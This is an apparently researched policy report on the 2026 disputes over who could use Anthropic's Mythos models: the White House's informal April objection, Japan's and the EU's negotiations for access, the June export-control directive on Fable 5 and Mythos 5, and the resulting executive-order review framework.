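The block lasted 34 days, from the first reports on 29 April to Anthropic's announcement on 2 June. The only organization publicly identified as possibly joining Project Glasswing in that time is a foreign telecom company whose start date is unclear. But several governments were negotiating for access, and their accounts are the best evidence of how far Anthropic and the administration shared the decision.

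### Bessent's promise to Japan

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was in Tokyo on 12 May, 13 days after the objection became public. He met Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, and officials from the country's three largest banks, MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corp. and Mizuho Bank. The Japanese government had asked the United States to give the banks access to Mythos.

Accounts of what Bessent told the bankers differ. *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (Jiji Press) reports that the American side signaled it would "positively consider" the idea. *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (Yamaguchi, Uranaka and Nussey, Reuters, 2026) cites a person with direct knowledge who expected the banks to have the model by late May. Katayama said on 22 May that Bessent had told her of plans to give the Japanese government and Japanese companies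 access within two weeks (*Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*, Jiji Press, 2026). She was describing her own meeting with him, so he may have been more cautious with the bankers.

The two weeks from 12 May ended on 26 May without access. Katayama told reporters on 29 May that when the Americans say two weeks, "it sometimes turns into four weeks", according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), an official translation. She thought US officials were probably still deciding how to handle an executive order on AI, which Trump had not yet signed. She also wondered how the model's relationship with the Pentagon affected the delay. She did not say that anyone in Washington had given her these reasons.

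Japan got access to a rival model before it got Mythos. OpenAI's strategy chief told Katayama that day that the company would give certain Japanese financial institutions GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work. Katayama said Japan had not had access to frontier AI until then. OpenAI had no dispute with the Pentagon to complicate its offer, but it too was coordinating foreign access with the US government.

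The Japanese government and some financial institutions got access to Mythos on 2 June, three weeks after Bessent's promise. Katayama announced it in Tokyo that night, having agreed to coordinate the timing with Anthropic's own announcement. She declined to name the institutions because their contracts were between private companies. She understood that the new users could now use the model, but said the start of actual work was "a separate matter". The date anyone in Japan first ran Mythos is not public.

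Katayama had also raised other essential industries with the Americans. Japan has 15 critical infrastructure sectors, including electricity and water, and by 5 June its government had not disclosed whether any company outside finance had access to Mythos, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026).

According to the Financial Services Agency's transcript of 2 June, she said Japan and the US Treasury had agreed "for some time" that the participants would include her government and some Japanese institutions. She thanked the American side for honoring a commitment between the two finance ministries. She described Anthropic as a private company in principle, but said the US government was "taking a leading role".

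Katayama had a reason to present the outcome as a diplomatic success, and she saw only part of events in Washington. Her account is still the strongest on-record evidence that a member of Trump's Cabinet promised a foreign government access to Anthropic's product. Bessent made the promise while the 70 organizations were still waiting, so by 12 May he can't have understood the April objection as ruling out every new user. Katayama got the impression that the Americans wanted to set a threshold of trustworthiness and admit whoever met it.

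### The European Union's longer wait

The European Union had no such promise. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states had demanded access, according to The Next Web (2026). After the finance ministers met on 4 May, their president, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, said Europe had to try to open channels with the United States.

European access faced obstacles besides the White House block. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, told a briefing on 11 May that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times but had held no concrete talks about access. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered its model on its own initiative, according to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*, a Croatian report of the briefing. Anthropic also turned down a European Parliament hearing on Mythos, citing short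 notice. Regnier then warned that once the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported.

On 28 May, the day Commission officials were due to meet Anthropic in San Francisco, Bloomberg reported that any final decision on EU access would likely require the US government's approval. Bloomberg cited one unnamed person for this, and another who said Anthropic was urgently working to expand access in Europe. The Miami Herald also ran the report, as *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*.

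At about the same time, CNBC went further, reporting that Anthropic had instructed EU officials to seek US permission. Its source was a person familiar with the talks, according to MEXC's *EU Seeks U.S. Talks Over AI Safety as Anthropic Plans Mythos Rollout* (2026), a summary reposted on a cryptocurrency exchange's website. The person also said the White House was worried about sharing Mythos with foreign governments in general. Quartz (2026), relaying CNBC's report, described it as Anthropic's position that Washington had to clear any access for foreign governments, which is a firmer claim than one anonymous source can support.

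If the source was right, Anthropic was making US consent a condition of access for at least one class of customer, although no known law required it to. A less flattering possibility is that Anthropic was not ready to admit the EU, or did not want to on the terms available, and found it convenient to send the officials to Washington. Its spokesperson said only that the San Francisco visit was part of the company's continuing engagement with the EU and other democracies.

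As of 28 May, EU and Trump administration officials had not set a date to meet. Over the weekend of 30–31 May, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Glasswing, according to people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The Commission is therefore unlikely to have won American consent by itself over that weekend. More probably, Anthropic and the administration had by then agreed on the wider expansion, which Anthropic announced two days later.

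Anthropic's offer did not give the EU immediate access. Dubois and Murgia (2026), in *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*, reported for the Financial Times that the two sides still had to agree how much Anthropic would see of the EU's systems while ENISA used the model. A source told Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the priority was a framework for "secure access". On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. The Commission confirmed on 1 July that the offer had not yet turned into "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

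ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, 156 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. The April objection can account for at most 34 of those days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The Commission has not said whether its new powers, which took effect on 2 August, helped. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which was already out, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

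### Who was deciding

The UK AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos before the April rollout, and on 1 June Dubois and Murgia knew of no other body outside the United States with access. The institute published results for a newer version in May, which suggests that the White House's objection to new organizations did not affect existing foreign access.

On 2 June, Katayama said the Americans had to consider an "earlier disclosure concerning access for the Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. She may have meant that other members already had Mythos, or only that the US government had discussed access with them.

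| Recipient | When it learned of its access | When it got access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Not public | Before the April rollout |
| Japanese government and some banks | 12 May, from Bessent | 2 June |
| ENISA | 30–31 May, from Anthropic | By 10 September, to Mythos 5 |
| The rest of the 150 or so organizations in the June expansion | Not public | After 2 June, once each met Anthropic's security requirements |

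Anthropic chose whom to propose, negotiated the terms and signed the contracts. US officials could hold a group back, and in Japan's case they told a foreign minister that access was coming before the company had announced anything. No source describes them forcing Anthropic to take a customer it did not want. In May a new foreign government probably needed both Anthropic and Washington to agree, and the European case suggests that Washington's agreement was not always the harder to get.

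In April, officials reportedly rejected a plan to widen access. By mid-May, the treasury secretary was discussing who would be included in the next plan, which is a larger role for the government than the April reports describe.

### The expansion on 2 June

Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 new organizations, more than twice the roughly 70 it had proposed in April. The new members were based in more than 15 countries, and many worked in fields that the first members had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many others were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits that maintain software that other organizations depend on.

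Anthropic did not name the members of the group, but a spokesperson told Reuters that it included government organizations (Reuters, *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners*, 2026, as carried in The Star). The announcement came a day after Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock market listing, but no source connects the two events.

Anthropic described its work with the US government and others before the expansion as "close collaboration", but did not mention that officials had objected to a smaller expansion. As far as is publicly known, the White House never announced that it had dropped its objection.

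It is unclear whether officials approved the new list. "Close collaboration" could mean a formal sign-off on every name or a series of friendly briefings. A White House official told The Washington Post that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, about 40 fewer than the 150 Anthropic announced. Anthropic reportedly disclosed roughly 50 others after that review, which may explain the gap.

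These numbers fit together in two ways. If the 50 were Glasswing's original members, about 40 of the newcomers were not on the list that officials say they reviewed, and Anthropic could have added them later, with or without asking. If the 50 were newcomers, adding them to the 111 gives about 160, close to the announced figure, but Anthropic would have let dozens of organizations in before officials knew about them. The first explanation is more likely because it requires less hidden activity and matches the known size of the original group.

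A dispute over one foreign recipient also suggests that officials had not approved everyone. Axios reported that around the start of June, the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organization had Mythos. The White House said the organization had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic described it as a global telecom company and said the threat wasn't needed to get Anthropic to revoke its access. Heise online's *Anthropic*, summarizing Wired's reporting, identifies the organization as South Korea's SK Telecom and describes the ties as alleged.

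If officials had knowingly approved SK Telecom, they would not have had to "learn" about its access. One office might have cleared the company without telling another, which would fit the poor coordination inside the administration that spring. SK Telecom may also never have been on a list that anyone in the government saw. No source gives the date it got access.

### What had changed since April

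Neither side has explained why 150 newcomers were acceptable in June when 70 had not been in April. Either officials stopped worrying about the number of newcomers, or something else had worried them more in April.

The best-supported explanation for why the block ended is that officials had looked at the names of the organizations involved. None of the April reports mentions a list, but by June 111 organizations had been reviewed and, according to Katayama, there was an agreement on Japanese participants. Anthropic didn't say whether its security requirements for newcomers were stricter than those for the first 50, so they may not have been a concession.

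Allied pressure probably helped end the block. Once Bessent had given Japan a date, refusing any expansion would have meant breaking his word, and the Europeans were complaining in public. Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, disagreed about the response to Mythos, so the outcome may partly reflect a shift of influence from Cairncross's office to the Treasury, though no source reports such a shift over access.

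The objection was also becoming harder to defend. OpenAI was giving Japanese banks access to a comparable model with the government's cooperation. On 28 May Anthropic said it expected to bring Mythos-class models to all its customers "in the coming weeks", once it had stronger safeguards. With a public release expected so soon, there was less to gain from denying access to a vetted water company.

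Anthropic's statements about those safeguards are hard to reconcile. On 28 May, it said it was making swift progress. Five days later, it wrote in the expansion announcement that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week after that, it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week, or it may have meant a higher standard than the one it applied to Fable 5.

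### Finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them

By the time of the expansion, the original partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. The company wrote that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real and tell the software's maintainers, who have to write and test a fix. Every user then has to install the update. Mythos can help write the fix, but people still do most of the checking.

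As of September, maintainers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws and only about 10% had been disclosed, according to the security researcher Patrick Garrity. In April, Anthropic had also put the fixed share below 1%. Both known flaws and fixes had increased since then, but the fixes had not caught up.

In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been reported to maintainers, so about 4% of reported flaws had been fixed. The September figure of 1% was a share of all discovered flaws, not just reported ones, so the rise to 4% does not show that patching had sped up.

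The ledger also omits many repairs. Mozilla announced 271 Firefox repairs in April, more than all the fixes in the ledger seven months later. A company can also repair flaws in its own private code without telling anyone. The public counts therefore reflect the backlog in open-source software, where small teams of maintainers receive reports from strangers, better than they reflect what Glasswing's large corporate members achieved.

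The figure of 10,000 may be too high as a count of serious problems. Garrity found that Mythos rated about 90% of the bugs it reported as high severity, while the projects' maintainers gave that rating to closer to 60%. If the same gap applied to the partners' findings, about 6,700 of the 10,000 would count as serious. Anthropic's contractors agreed with the model far more often in April, but they reviewed only 198 reports, and maintainers know better how people use their software.

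In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which offers free scans to open-source projects that sign up. The scans give more projects a chance to find their flaws. But no human reviews the reports before they go out, so more of the checking falls to the maintainers, who were already the slowest part of the process.

### What five weeks cost

The backlog is the best argument that the delay did little harm, because organizations that can't repair the flaws they already know about seem to gain nothing from finding more of them five weeks earlier. The argument applies only to organizations that already have a backlog.

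Suppose a company makes control software for water plants, and nobody has searched its code with a powerful model before. Mythos finds 100 serious flaws as soon as the company gets access, and its programmers can fix ten a week. They finish on 13 July if they start on 4 May, and on 17 August if they start on 8 June. Starting five weeks later leaves every flaw open five weeks longer, even when repairs are slow.

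If the company already knew about 100 equally serious flaws from other tools on 4 May, its programmers would be busy until 13 July either way. Waiting until 8 June for access to Mythos would not harm the company unless the model found a more serious flaw that should be fixed first.

Open-source maintainers overwhelmed with reports were closer to the second case. Many of the June newcomers were probably closer to the first, since they came from industries that Glasswing had barely reached. The five-week delay was a real loss for them, though nobody knows how many flaws they found or how quickly they fixed them.

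Hospitals and water utilities mostly don't write the software they run. Katayama pointed out that only companies such as Microsoft or Apple could do all the testing themselves, and that ordinary companies would depend on outside specialists. A hospital with early access could have learned that a system was unsafe and perhaps disconnected it, but would usually have had to wait for the vendor to fix it. Delaying access for vendors therefore probably mattered more than delaying it for utilities and hospitals.

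The delay in actual use was also probably shorter than 34 days. Anthropic would still have had to check the 70 organizations' security and set up their accounts in April, and it could have done some of that during the talks. Japan used its wait to set up a working group of government and industry, which Katayama called "a Japanese version of Glasswing". Its first meeting was due on 14 May, before any member had a frontier model. Organizations elsewhere could prepare similarly, or search their code with the models already on sale.

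Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months of June, possibly without safeguards. A 34-day delay is about 9% to 19% of that period, a noticeable share of the time defenders had to prepare. Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. Seventy organizations are a tiny fraction of that number, although Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It did not explain how it reached that estimate.

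No one can trace a later attack to the delay from public evidence. An investigator would have to show that the victim, or the maker of its software, was among the 70, whose names are secret. The investigator would also have to show that the attacker used a flaw Mythos would have found, and that a repair begun in May would have reached the victim before the attack, while the one begun in June did not. For each flaw, the attack would have to fall within a window of about five weeks, whose dates depend on how fast the organization makes and installs repairs. Most of the known flaws in the public counts were still unfixed months later, so their windows had not yet opened.

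There is also too little evidence to credit the block with preventing an attack. The reported concern about SK Telecom suggests that checking new members was worthwhile, but it arose despite the block, and nobody has published evidence that the company misused the model. The record supports at most a modest setback for defenders, mainly organizations with no large backlog and no good substitute for Mythos.

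### From chosen partners to access tiers

Anthropic gradually replaced the system of hand-picked members that had made the April dispute possible. In August it widened defenders' access to Mythos 5 through cybersecurity companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The company also set up a fund of $35 million in usage credits to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities, which takes longer than finding them.

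On 6 October Anthropic launched a larger version of its Cyber Verification Program, which it had first planned in April for security professionals doing legitimate work that the safeguards on its public models would block. Security teams apply for whichever of the three tiers suits their work. Anthropic says all three give access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, and that qualifying users face fewer automatic blocks. Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier. In its short notice, Anthropic does not mention any government role in deciding who qualifies.

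## From an unwritten objection to written orders

On 2 June, the day Anthropic announced the expansion of Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government tests of powerful AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, and the company switched both off for everyone. By the end of June, OpenAI had also held back a public launch at the administration's request.

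### The executive order of 2 June

The White House had been considering a formal role in vetting new models since early May, while the 70 organizations waited. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials publicly likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before they are sold. The executive order Trump signed was much weaker than that plan.

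Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May, but postponed the ceremony hours before it was due to start (The Washington Times, 2026). He said he did not like "certain aspects" of the order. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He also said he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

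Mitchell calls the May version broader, and The Washington Times describes it as a voluntary form of prescreening. Tech Policy Press found that both versions described the process as voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing, which suggests that Trump did not remove a licensing scheme at the last minute.

Anthropic was involved in this work early on. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post of 30 June, describes ten weeks of work with the government, including the Treasury and the national cyber director's office, on the approach behind the order. Ten weeks before 30 June was 21 April, so these talks had probably begun by the time officials objected to the 70 organizations. Both subjects may have come up in the same meetings. If so, Anthropic would have had another reason to wait, since it was helping to shape a policy that would affect all its later releases. No source reports that Anthropic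 agreed to wait in return for a say in the policy.

The order's text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with four parts:

- The government uses classified tests to measure models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
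- A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count.
- A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- A developer can work with the government to choose the partners who get the model early.

In the text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, though news reports usually described them as a period before public release. A company planning something like Glasswing would therefore show its model to the government before giving it to any outside member, and then decide with officials who the early members would be.

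Anthropic and the White House had disagreed about nearly the same thing in April, but the order has no procedure for settling such a disagreement. If a developer wants 120 partners and officials want 50, the order gives neither side the final decision.

Under clause 3(c), officials cannot cite the section on frontier models as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Clause 5(a) expressly preserves their powers under other laws. A company could not enforce clause 3(c) in court, because the order creates no rights against the government.

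The clause would not have prevented the April objection. An official who tells a company that the White House opposes its plans has not created a licensing requirement, even if the company then drops the plans.

The order also gave responsibility, which officials had been fighting over that spring, jointly to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA. Sean Cairncross's office, which had led the response to Mythos, got a consulting role. The Commerce Department also had only a consulting role, through its standards institute, but it was the department that acted against Anthropic ten days later.

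### The warning from Amazon and the suspected Chinese access

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that the company's researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article, bases this account on several outlets' reports. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative, since an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for its feedback. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

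There is good evidence that this warning led to the directive. Anthropic confirmed that the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, and Sacks wrote that the warning came from a trusted partner of both sides.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, played down Jassy's part at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, was responsible for such assessments. Both accounts could be right if the call prompted the evaluation, though officials would have had only about a day to complete it. They already had some knowledge of Fable 5's safeguards, because Anthropic had worked with the US government to test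 them in the weeks before launch.

The evidence that suspected Chinese access played a part is much weaker. It comes from one unnamed person cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), who said officials suspected a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got access or how the White House found out. Nolan's summary connects the group to the weakness Amazon found, but Albergotti's article does not.

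Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about Fable 5. The suspicion might have concerned SK Telecom, whose alleged Chinese ties had already alarmed officials, but no source makes that connection.

In June, as in April, officials began informally. According to Sacks, they asked Amodei to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and he refused. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them, and that Bessent had told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. Amodei argued that Amazon had found only a narrow weakness.

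A source familiar with Anthropic gave Nolan a different account, saying the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if officials spent the day discussing a faulty safeguard and raised national security only at the end.

### The letter of 12 June

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an "is informed" letter, Commerce's quickest way to impose export controls. Anthropic needed a license before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff.

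Some reports, including Albergotti's, described this as limiting the models to US citizens. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that the definition Commerce used also exempts lawful residents.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)). The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia (15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)).

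The letter went far beyond those countries, requiring a license for a programmer in Canada as well as for a Chinese intelligence officer. Mayer Brown called such a worldwide requirement unprecedented, although it accepted that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. It also noted that Commerce still had three advisory opinions on its website, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that companies had widely relied on them to conclude that remote use of software was not an export.

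Kessler told the House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but Commerce can send an "is informed" letter without their agreement. This helps explain how the government could act so quickly, a few weeks after its offices had struggled to agree on a response to Mythos.

The letter didn't fully explain the decision. Anthropic said it gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The public learned the letter's terms from Anthropic that evening, and Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. Most of the explanation for the decision came from Sacks's post and unnamed officials.

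Commerce had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time and had little chance of sorting the users of Fable 5, a mass-market product, in one evening. It therefore disabled both models for everyone. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 before it went offline. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

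Anthropic complied, but objected that the weakness was too minor to justify recalling a product. It later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Spencer Fane.

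These arguments concern what Amazon's researchers had obtained, but officials seem to have been more worried about what someone might obtain next. An administration official told Axios that the other models on the market did not exceed the level of Mythos, so a hole in their safeguards mattered less. By that reasoning, even a narrow gap in Fable 5's safeguards was a warning, because the underlying model was much more dangerous. Anthropic had said that all safeguards then in use had weaknesses of this kind and that someone would probably find broader ones eventually. It was relying on monitoring to catch people who exploited them.

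The same official said any future model above Mythos's level would need to go through the government before release. That sounds much like the preclearance that Trump had declined to authorize in his order less than two weeks earlier.

### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the first weekend. Co-founder Tom Brown later met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

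On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model, but Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

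Glasswing had about 200 members at the time, roughly twice as many organizations as the letter covered. Anthropic called the organizations in the letter "the approved set of providers", which referred to permission much more plainly than either side had in public in April. The list may have drawn on the 111 names that officials reportedly reviewed in the spring, but no source reports this.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

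Anthropic had also trained a new safeguard that it said blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, but Fable 5 would refuse more harmless programming requests as a result. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the original safeguards, the case for a worldwide ban looks weaker, though officials could answer that even strong safeguards needed repair once someone had found a way around them.

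Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

The government still had a part in choosing who could use Mythos 5 after the controls ended. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with officials to extend access to the rest of its American and foreign Glasswing partners. Without the license requirement, this coordination had no more known legal force than the April talks.

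By then, however, both sides knew what officials might do if it failed. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next AI company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the executive order.

### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was dealing with a similar request while Anthropic negotiated. On 26 June, the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for some users, OpenAI announced its new model, GPT-5.6, but gave access only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, quotes both statements.

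It is not entirely clear who chose the partners. OpenAI said it had "shared" their participation with the government, while Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved them. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad one.

The GPT-5.6 request resembles the April objection more closely than the June directive does. Officials asked a company to limit access, the company complied, and nobody has published the request or identified a law behind it. But OpenAI itself disclosed the request on launch day, so the public did not have to learn about it from unnamed sources.

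OpenAI had also just seen Commerce act after Anthropic reportedly turned down an informal request, a precedent Anthropic did not have in April. The Center for American Progress argues that this amounted to an implicit threat. OpenAI called the limited launch a short-term step and the best path to wider release, and has not publicly attributed its decision to fear. The two explanations are compatible, since seeing what happened to Anthropic could have led OpenAI to expect that cooperation was the fastest route.

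In April, officials had resisted Anthropic's expansion but not, as far as is known, OpenAI's. By late June they were holding back both companies, so hostility to Anthropic can't by itself explain how the administration treated new models. It may still have affected how harshly officials acted. OpenAI received a request and faced a 12-day delay, while Anthropic was given a legal order that took a product away from its users.

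### The framework finished in August

Agencies completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later and said the administration would discuss the framework with companies on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

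Accounts conflict over how much the companies knew. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of Axios' reporting. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta had not seen details before the August meeting. Perhaps the first three had commented on an early draft but not seen the finished version.

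The executive order required the tests of hacking ability to be classified. Keeping them secret makes sense because people who saw them might train a model to pass them. But officials could explain other parts of the framework, such as how a developer asks for a review or how officials help choose early partners, without revealing the tests. One official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

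The secrecy is a particular problem for developers outside the largest companies, who may not know whether the process would cover their models or what it would require of them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right called in September for the process to be published, and notes that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview.

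The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or even say that one had taken place. The group Protect Democracy then obtained 132 pages of records through a freedom of information request and a lawsuit. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* on 15 September that the pages had revealed the framework only "very partly". The White House is not known to have published it since.

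### The November models and Congress

Companies were using the government's review process by September, when Altman told Axios that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". No public account explains how the government handled the models released in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the GPT-6.2 Astra launch on 17 November without mentioning any federal clearance. Both companies may have submitted their models confidentially.

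Bloomberg reports that OpenAI abandoned an earlier version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. OpenAI made that decision itself because the model was not good enough at staying within users' limits and at reporting what it had done. Nothing suggests that the government blocked it.

In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a separate, voluntary accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The reported terms concern how companies monitor their models and do not settle who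 may use them.

Congress has questioned the administration but has not passed a law on who decides when companies may release frontier models. House members wrote to Commerce about the directive within a week (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). The committee that heard Kessler pressed him about relying on private letters. Bills that would require government review, such as the American AI Security Act introduced on 10 November, were still in committee, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

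Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and are likely to press for AI safety legislation when they take over in January. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### April and June compared

The June directive was more formal and far more disruptive than the April objection, but it ended sooner. The April dates below start from the first news reports.

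| | April objection | June directive |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Claude Mythos Preview, which about 50 organizations already had | Fable 5, which was public, and Mythos 5, which was restricted |
| **Form** | A private objection, probably spoken, known through unnamed sources | A letter signed by Lutnick, later published by Bloomberg |
| **Stated reason** | Security concerns, according to unnamed sources, one of whom added a worry about compute | A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, according to Sacks; the letter itself gave no details |
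| **Legal basis** | None known | 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) and 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), applied in a new way |
| **Scope** | About 70 proposed organizations; existing members kept their access | All foreign nationals; Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone |
| **Duration** | 34 days, from 29 April to 2 June | 18 days, from 12 to 30 June; 14 days for the US organizations cleared to use Mythos 5 |
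| **Way out** | Talks, and reportedly a review of 111 names; the White House never announced an end | A new safeguard, three commitments and two further letters; Commerce can reimpose the controls |

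## Whether the objection amounted to a veto over AI releases

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser on AI, had called the objection "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" by 1 May, two days after it became public. Other commentators wrote of a veto or prior restraint. The White House and Anthropic described ordinary cooperation. They mostly agreed that officials had objected and that Anthropic had waited. Whether that was a veto depends largely on what officials would have done if Anthropic had gone ahead, which is unknown.

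### How commentators and the two sides described it

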